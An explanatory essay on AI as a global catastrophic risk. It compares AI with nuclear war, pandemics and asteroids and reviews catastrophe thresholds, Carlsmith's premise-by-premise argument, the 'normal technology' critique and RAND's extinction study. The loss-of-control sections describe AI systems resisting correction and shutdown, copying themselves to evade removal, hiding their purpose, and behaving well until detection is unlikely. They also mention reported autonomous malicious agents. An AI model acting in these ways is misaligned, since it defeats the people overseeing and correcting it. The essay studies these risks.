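# AI catastrophe as a global risk: what it shares with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, and how such risks can be studied

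## What counts as a global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to people worldwide. Nuclear war, severe pandemics and large asteroid impacts are the standard examples. The most severe of these risks are called existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Carl Sagan and Jonathan Schell wrote about such outcomes in the early 1980s in the context of nuclear war, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced much of the subject's academic vocabulary two decades later. The field is still small, but it grew from about 10 published studies in 2010 to about 150 in 2023. Over the past decade, researchers' attention has moved from climate change towards artificial intelligence.

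People disagree about whether AI belongs on the list. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of prominent signatories, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) urges readers to take the warning seriously, noting that many of the experts who signed are independent of industry. Their independence removes one reason for doubt, but the signatures record only their judgement, which nobody can check without knowing the reasoning behind it.

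Researchers who class AI with nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk are claiming that AI systems could cause damage on that scale by some describable route, whether misuse, loss of control, accident or slow accumulation of harm. This implies nothing about how likely the catastrophe is, and AI need not cause harm in the same way as a bomb or a virus. Like researchers who study asteroid impacts, they have to find evidence for or against the claim without waiting for the event.

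### Endurable and terminal risks

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured the size of a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly the event would affect each person in the group) and its probability (the best current estimate that the event will happen). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six types of risk. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A worldwide recession is global and endurable, and a genocide that destroys a people is local and terminal. Bostrom reserved the term "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, and thought that all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified.

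Bostrom's term "endurable" covers worse disasters than the word suggests, including a conventional world war and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The classification therefore depends on whether humanity could recover, which is usually what people know least about beforehand.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 applies the term existential risk only to outcomes that would end in human extinction, and calls a risk globally catastrophic if it could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's. Definitions of extinction also vary, and some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

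Several of the AI scenarios that worry researchers leave most people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three things a catastrophe could destroy: biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and meaningful human agency. It argues that a death toll cannot measure all three, and that a description of the damage cannot show whether the damage is permanent. Two societies could suffer the same losses, but only one might still have the means to rebuild.

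### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Many studies set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses that figure but counts people "affected", without specifying deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a far lower threshold of "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction requires more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

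The figures are much lower in documents that govern AI companies. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises as vague, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, sets a lower threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful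 human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. An amendment replaced that number with California's "more than 50", according to the law firm Cooley's note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

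The thresholds of 50 people and 800 million people differ by a factor of 16 million, and they serve different purposes. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and these duties would be useless if they began only after a tenth of humanity had died.

The choice of definition determines whether the 1918 influenza pandemic counts as a global catastrophe. It was the deadliest pandemic of the twentieth century and killed 50 to 100 million people, well above both Chin's threshold and the 10-million threshold. But those deaths were about 3 to 6% of the world's population, so a 10% threshold that counts only deaths excludes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* nonetheless lists it as an example of a catastrophic risk, which makes sense only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and survived.

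Suppose that an AI model, with no human supervising it, carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion worth of equipment and records but kills nobody. California law would treat the event as a catastrophe, but it would fall below every threshold for a global catastrophe. A claim that "catastrophic" AI incidents have become more likely could therefore describe two very different situations, and readers need to know the threshold to tell which one is meant.

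A death threshold alone would also include cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million, though nobody intends to count them. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues point this out in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) and infer that the 10-million definition must be meant for new and sudden events. But that reading excludes harm that builds up slowly, as some AI harms might. Willis and colleagues chose to include slow processes and to consider, besides deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives.

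The 10% threshold is more useful for comparing AI with nuclear war, because almost every hazard meets the 50-death threshold, which therefore doesn't distinguish between them. But the 10% threshold measures only deaths. An AI system that took lasting control of human affairs without killing anyone would not meet it, yet would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of the literature found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe.

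### What makes these risks hard to study

Unlike ordinary dangers such as fires and car crashes, the hardest of these risks have few or no past cases, involve extreme harm, and give people little chance to learn from failure. In a 2018 chapter summarised on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* page, Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett name the lack of precedent and the extreme, possibly infinite, severity among the fundamental challenges. They add that many of these risks are interconnected. AI, for example, could make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, as well as being a danger in its own right.

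Bostrom's main argument was that societies learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents through repeated trial and error, which is impossible with an existential catastrophe because it can happen only once. This argument is conclusive for extinction but weaker for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since the survivors could study what went wrong. Researchers also disagree about how much can be learned in advance from smaller failures. Bostrom himself noted that small asteroid impacts help to estimate the odds of large ones.

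A global catastrophic risk need not be improbable, so low probability is not on this list. Writers often describe these risks as "low-probability, high-impact" events, which is accurate for some of them. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres across strikes the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, or 1 chance in 100,000 per century. They estimate that a supervolcanic eruption occurs about once in 15,000 years, or roughly 1 chance in 150 per century. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war during the twenty-first century range from negligible to more than 80%. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between the two superpowers at between one in three and even. If he was right, nuclear war was a global catastrophic risk with a high probability. Researchers have to investigate how likely each hazard is, and including low probability in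 the definition would prejudge the answer for AI.

### Five hazards compared

The RAND assessment exists because the 2022 Act required the US government to examine six hazards together: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues reviewed the unclassified literature on each and asked the same questions of all six. The table below, which leaves out climate change, draws on their findings for past cases, theory and rates of change, but its warning times are rough figures from general knowledge.

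| Hazard | Past cases | Physical theory | Human adversary | Warning time | Possibility of recovery | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Large impacts in the geological record, none in recorded history | Strong: astronomers can calculate orbits | None | Years or decades for a known object; little or none for an undetected one | Likely after small impacts; the largest could cause extinction | Very slow; risk steady or falling |
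| Supervolcano | Several in the geological record, none in recorded history | Partial: regional effects clearer than timing or global effects | None | Uncertain, perhaps weeks to years | Likely for the species, uncertain for many societies | Very slow; risk steady |
| Pandemic | Many | Good for natural disease, weaker for engineered pathogens | Only in a deliberate release | Days to months after the first cases | Humanity recovered every time; unknown for engineered pathogens | Years, with travel and biotechnology |
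| Nuclear war | Two bombs used in war, in 1945; no nuclear exchange | Strong for direct effects, weaker for effects on climate | Yes | Minutes after a launch, though a crisis may build for weeks | Uncertain | Days, with political decisions |
| AI catastrophe | None | No equivalent | Yes in misuse; in loss of control, possibly the AI system | Unknown | Unknown; depends on whether people can still correct the systems | Months, with new models |

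AI and nuclear war have the most in common in the column on adversaries. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile government or a terrorist group adapts to defences, and so might an AI system that worked against its operators. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to future ones. AI and nuclear war differ in how well theory can predict the damage. Physicists can calculate the blast from a warhead of a given size, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting the damage an AI system will do from its design. Asteroid impact has the best evidence of the five risks, but that evidence comes from dating craters and tracking orbits, techniques that have no counterpart for AI.

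In 2024, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk and little rigorous modelling. AI systems have since changed more than anything else in the table. The study's conclusion about recovery is less dated. Willis and colleagues had high confidence that humanity can recover from disasters short of a catastrophe, medium confidence in what is known about recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence about whether survivors could rebuild after civilisation had collapsed, a gap that affects all five hazards.

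### Probability and expected loss

With no past cases to count, most researchers in this field use probability to mean a degree of belief rather than a frequency. It measures how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A physicist who thought this exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls would have put the probability at 0.001. We now know that ignition was physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that decisions can rest only on what people believe at the time. On this view, the test was an existential risk when it took place.

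Economists often measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets they would accept. Bostrom pointed out that this method fails here because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The urn avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the physicist's belief was reasonable.

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills 800 million people gives an expected loss of 8 million deaths per century. A disease that reliably kills 80,000 people a year gives the same figure. This is why an unlikely catastrophe can deserve as much attention as a common disease. But the calculation doesn't show how much harder the catastrophe is to study. Doctors can learn from new cases of the disease every year, while a century will most likely pass without the catastrophe. If its true probability is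 0.1% rather than 1%, the expected loss drops to 800,000 deaths per century.

The method is even harder to apply to extinction, because the answer depends on whether to count people who would otherwise have been born. Willis and colleagues cite the philosopher William MacAskill for the possibility of 80 trillion future people. With that many, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 80 million lives, and preventing it could outrank almost any present need. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, have reason to accept this. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". If the harm is infinite, as Baum and Barrett allow it might be, the calculation no longer works, because any probability above zero yields the same infinite expected loss.

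Willis and colleagues decided not to base their comparison on such products. The evidence was too thin for several of the hazards, including AI, and the processes behind the six were so different that a single scale would have hidden more than it showed. Instead, they described how each hazard could unfold and which steps in that process experts understand.

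## How AI could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic

The argument that machines could endanger humanity is older than computers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to dominate people, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines could eventually take control. Later versions lay out the steps by which an AI system could lead to disaster, so that readers can consider whether each step could happen and what it would require. Such arguments were the first evidence on the subject because there was no past AI catastrophe to examine.

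Most scenarios for harm on this scale follow one of four routes. People could use AI as a weapon, which researchers call misuse. AI systems could act against human intentions when nobody can stop them, which is known as loss of control. A faulty system could fail while running something essential, such as a power grid. Smaller harms could also build up until societies were too weak to recover from a shock. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an overview published after researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned of the danger, lists misuse and loss of control as the two routes that experts generally worry about.

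Each route can begin with a local event, so anyone arguing that it could lead to a global catastrophe has to explain how the harm would spread. In a pandemic, every patient can infect others, and in a nuclear war, every strike gives the other side a reason to strike back. AI has no single mechanism of this kind, and the four routes depend on different properties of the technology.

### Misuse

One route to catastrophe is an attack with a biological weapon. A group that wants to kill many people but lacks the expertise gets help from an AI model, obtains materials and equipment, produces a pathogen and releases it. Chin classes this route as linear because each step leads directly to the next. AI matters most at the step where the group needs expertise. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one motivated person with AI assistance might do what used to take a team of experts and substantial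 resources.

Such expertise has always been scarce, partly because experts take years to train. But a trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. Some developers publish theirs as "open-weight" models, which nobody can recall afterwards. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to the difficulty of getting enriched uranium for nuclear weapons.

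A virus spreads by itself, but someone has to download an AI model and decide to act. Copying the model would increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack, and contagion would increase the number of victims of each attack. Chemical weapons are not contagious, so an attacker would have to use them many times to kill as many people as a pandemic. Malicious software can spread by itself, but it could do comparable harm only by disabling something that very many people depend on.

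Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make information easier to get, but they doubt that this is enough, because attackers would still need materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how (skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down). Governments can tighten checks on these, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic biological material, whether or not the buyer has used AI. The disagreement is therefore about how much a lack of information contributes to the difficulty of making such a weapon, which experiments can answer better than argument.

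### Loss of control

The classic argument about loss of control combines two theses that Bostrom formulated. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. In Bostrom's illustration, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people without hostility, because they could switch it off.

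In a more practical version, developers train a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and they deploy it because it behaves well in tests. The system gains access to money, computers or infrastructure. It resists correction because correction would interfere with its goals, and eventually people can no longer stop it. According to Axios, abilities such as long-term planning, concealment and resistance to shutdown would have to improve a great deal first. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

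The harm from a power-seeking AI system could become global because the system would adapt to whatever people did against it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people containing it, as the AI system would. The system might also make so many back-up copies of itself that people could remove it only by an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet.

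Nuclear war is a closer comparison because it also involves an adversary. Governments have relied on deterrence, the threat of devastating retaliation, to prevent it. Carlsmith points out that an AI system may have no "return address" for retaliation and may need very different conditions to survive than people do. He adds that people would have advantages too, since they built the world's infrastructure for human use.

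Most losses of control would be much smaller. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade them by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. To keep small failures from growing, Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions that its task requires.

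### Accidents in critical systems

An AI system could also cause a disaster without having harmful goals or being misused. Stix and colleagues call such failures "pure malfunctions" and think some might occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. Such a disaster could begin when the operators of a power grid, a stock exchange or a hospital network hand decisions to a system with an undetected flaw. An unusual situation then exposes the flaw, other systems act on the faulty output, and the failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

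A failure can be widespread from the start if the same model is running in many places. Engineers often duplicate critical equipment so that a second unit takes over when the first fails, but if both units run the same model, one flaw can disable both. Safety engineers use the term "common cause" for a condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and this mistake was present in every hospital that installed the tool.

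Speed adds to the danger, because automated systems can react to each other faster than their operators can follow. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that small failures will sometimes combine into catastrophes in any complex system whose parts are tightly coupled, so that a fault in one quickly affects the others. Regulators can loosen the coupling. They introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part.

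Unlike a virus, which goes on reproducing, a faulty AI model stops giving wrong instructions once its operators disconnect it. The blackouts or market crashes it could cause would also kill far fewer people than a severe pandemic. An AI accident is therefore most likely to reach that scale by setting off a different hazard. If an AI warning system mistakenly reported incoming missiles, leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and the harm would come from nuclear escalation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which covers biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions, likewise finds that AI risk arises from interactions and doesn't belong to any one of these domains.

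### Slow accumulation of harm

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive" for scenarios in which a single superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) that can reach almost everything at once causes an abrupt catastrophe. In her "accumulative" alternative, many ordinary AI systems each do smaller damage to a particular part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile. Society weakens until an event that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

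Her example is set in 2040. By then, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers can enter critical networks through household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer believe any source of information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

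Irreversibility makes this route catastrophic, since a society that could repair each harm as it arose would never reach the final collapse. Kasirzadeh compares it with the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear arsenals, where each addition seems minor. People can recognise a pandemic from its first deaths, but in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals, without any "clear, dramatic moment". The loss might even feel convenient.

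Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that modern societies depend on each other far more than past ones did, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The example supports her point about how far a shock can spread, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, because economies largely recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that her scenario still relies heavily on deliberate attackers. They consider slow harms that need no attacker, such as growing inequality and mass surveillance, extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

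### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy presents the loss-of-control route as an argument that readers can check premise by premise. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. The table lists the premises, which all cover the period up to 2070, and the probability Carlsmith assigned to each.

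| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
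| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply the probabilities. The product is 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

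Modest changes in the probabilities of the premises can produce a revision of that size. If premises 3 and 5 were each 60% likely instead of 40%, the product would be about 12%. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for all the premises, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also listed ways that multiplying a chain of guesses can mislead.

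Premise 5 accounts for most of the difference between a disaster and a global catastrophe. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Premise 4 could therefore come true in what most people would remember as a bad year for the economy. Carlsmith gave premise 5 a fairly high probability because he thought that a world in which premise 4 had come true would probably already be in serious trouble.

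Events since 2021 have mostly made premises 1 and 2 more likely. Carlsmith had doubted premise 2 because collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any planning. Companies have since worked hard to build AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. If we treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other figures, the product rises to about 10%. The remaining disagreement is almost entirely about premises 3, 4 and 5.

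### The premises that critics reject

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect people to remain in control of it. Their reasons count against all three of the disputed premises. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a factory to run. Organisations would therefore not want to deploy a system with dangerous goals. If someone did, financial controls, safety regulation and cybersecurity would limit what it could do.

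This reasoning assumes that a system's behaviour in minor tasks is a guide to its behaviour in major ones. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well until long after deployment, because the risk of detection would be too great if it tried to seize power earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to help them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that control is not enough without alignment, which means giving a system the goals its developers intended.

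Carlsmith shares some of the critics' optimism. He expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and thinks frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. But he thinks this kind of correction could fail if AI advanced too quickly for people to learn from the failures, or if cautious developers lost out to competitors who didn't spend money on making their systems safe.

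The evidence so far is inconclusive. Axios reports recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, so developers evidently deploy systems that behave in ways they did not intend. None of these cases caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, and they are little evidence of whether people could contain a much more capable system. Premise 6 is less disputed, although Carlsmith notes that someone who expected AI systems to create a good future might reject it.

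### What extinction would require

The most concrete case against extreme severity is RAND's May 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried.

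They concluded that AI probably could not use nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, the fallout would not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

The team found it harder to rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

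The climate route had a similar result. Carbon dioxide alone would leave some regions habitable, perhaps near the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent greenhouse gases would leave no habitable regions. That is less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year.

The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. That is fair, but the team's hypothesis held only for nuclear war. The team is sceptical mainly because an AI system would need four abilities to carry out the other two scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. A system that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen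 by accident, though he thinks someone might unintentionally create a system with all four abilities.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI system that took control in a similar way, it argued, could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands and made the threat of more bombing believable. An AI system would need some equivalent, which is close to Vermeer's requirement of control over physical systems. Still, the reply is right that people can lose control even if most of them survive.

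The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligent system would use only the three methods people had already thought of. One reader replied that the critics should describe a fourth. This exchange seems unlikely to settle the question, because failing to think of other methods is weak evidence that no others exist and gives no reason to think they do.

RAND's result also gives little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would far exceed the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and a full nuclear exchange probably would too. According to the Observatory's reply, the full study treats two nuclear dangers as serious: AI-generated disinformation could deceive people with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or an AI system could gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

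### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do less harm than many researchers fear, partly because new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. The essay's figures on AI use are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI use has grown a great deal since then, but the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, concluded in 2026 that economic growth and unemployment still looked as one would expect if AI were a normal technology.

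If AI does spread slowly, regulators and operators will have time to find faults before it runs many systems that people's lives depend on, which is a good reason to worry less about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such accidents with those in nuclear power, where the harm falls largely on the country that was careless. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build power stations. But their essay leaves out military AI, where an accident could most easily lead to a nuclear war.

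Slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their 2026 essay and rely instead on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the early years of the internet, a 15-year-old could bring down major websites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, quicker repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended and that governments have done little about it.

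Cybersecurity may be too favourable an example. Defenders learned from a long series of attacks that killed few people, and a company can often repair its software within days, whereas a country facing a new pathogen might wait months for a vaccine while people died. Resilience would still reduce the harm, but much of it would have to be built before the first attack.

Other critics, such as the AI Futures Project, dispute that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to do much of the equivalent work itself. Organisations might not let it, however, and on that point the historical evidence favours Narayanan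 and Kapoor.

### How far argument can go

The arguments make a reasonable case that AI could cause a global catastrophe by several routes, and they identify what each route would require. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Carlsmith's premises are compatible with any probability from 1% to 40%, depending on the numbers a reader chooses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios he also said that anyone who gives such an estimate is making "a wild guess".

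Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would help less because so much depends on how events unfold. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a risk lower priority for being speculative in this sense. The asteroid example supports that objection, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by taking more measurements.

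It is less obvious what to measure for AI, but the arguments can help researchers decide. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims that researchers can investigate. One is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Systems that cannot tell the difference will find it much harder to behave well only while someone is testing them.

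## The chance that a risk calculation is itself wrong

Carlsmith's 5%, like every other probability for a catastrophe that has never happened, comes from an argument. If that argument contains an unnoticed mistake, the number may be badly wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much difference this possibility makes and found that it matters most for the lowest, most reassuring estimates.

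Suppose that a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its authors cannot have allowed for mistakes they don't know about, so their figure is really the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write this as P(X|A), where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to worry needs P(X), the overall probability of disaster, which includes the possibility that the argument fails:

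P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The report's own figure of one in a billion adds almost nothing to that, so P(X) is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. If the disaster did happen, the report would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

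The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than medical researchers, but their rate is unlikely to be anywhere near one in a billion. The chance of disaster if the report is flawed is harder to estimate, and there are no comparable statistics.

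### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. When astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, their theory is Newton's account of gravity, their model specifies which bodies matter and where they are, and their calculation turns this into a chance of impact. The theory only needs to be accurate enough for the purpose. Since all three have to hold, P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is the product of their probabilities. If each were 99% reliable, the whole argument would be about 97% reliable.

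Calculation errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, but still think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

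Errors of theory are rarer and harder to guard against. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test, which the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, is an example of a faulty model. Its designers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, and they knew that the stakes were high. They expected an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but got 15 million. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7 in the fuel, and these reactions turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited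 islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project had already faced a calculation with much higher stakes. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of an atomic explosion might start runaway fusion in the air. Teller raised this with colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, and they concluded that such a reaction would not happen.

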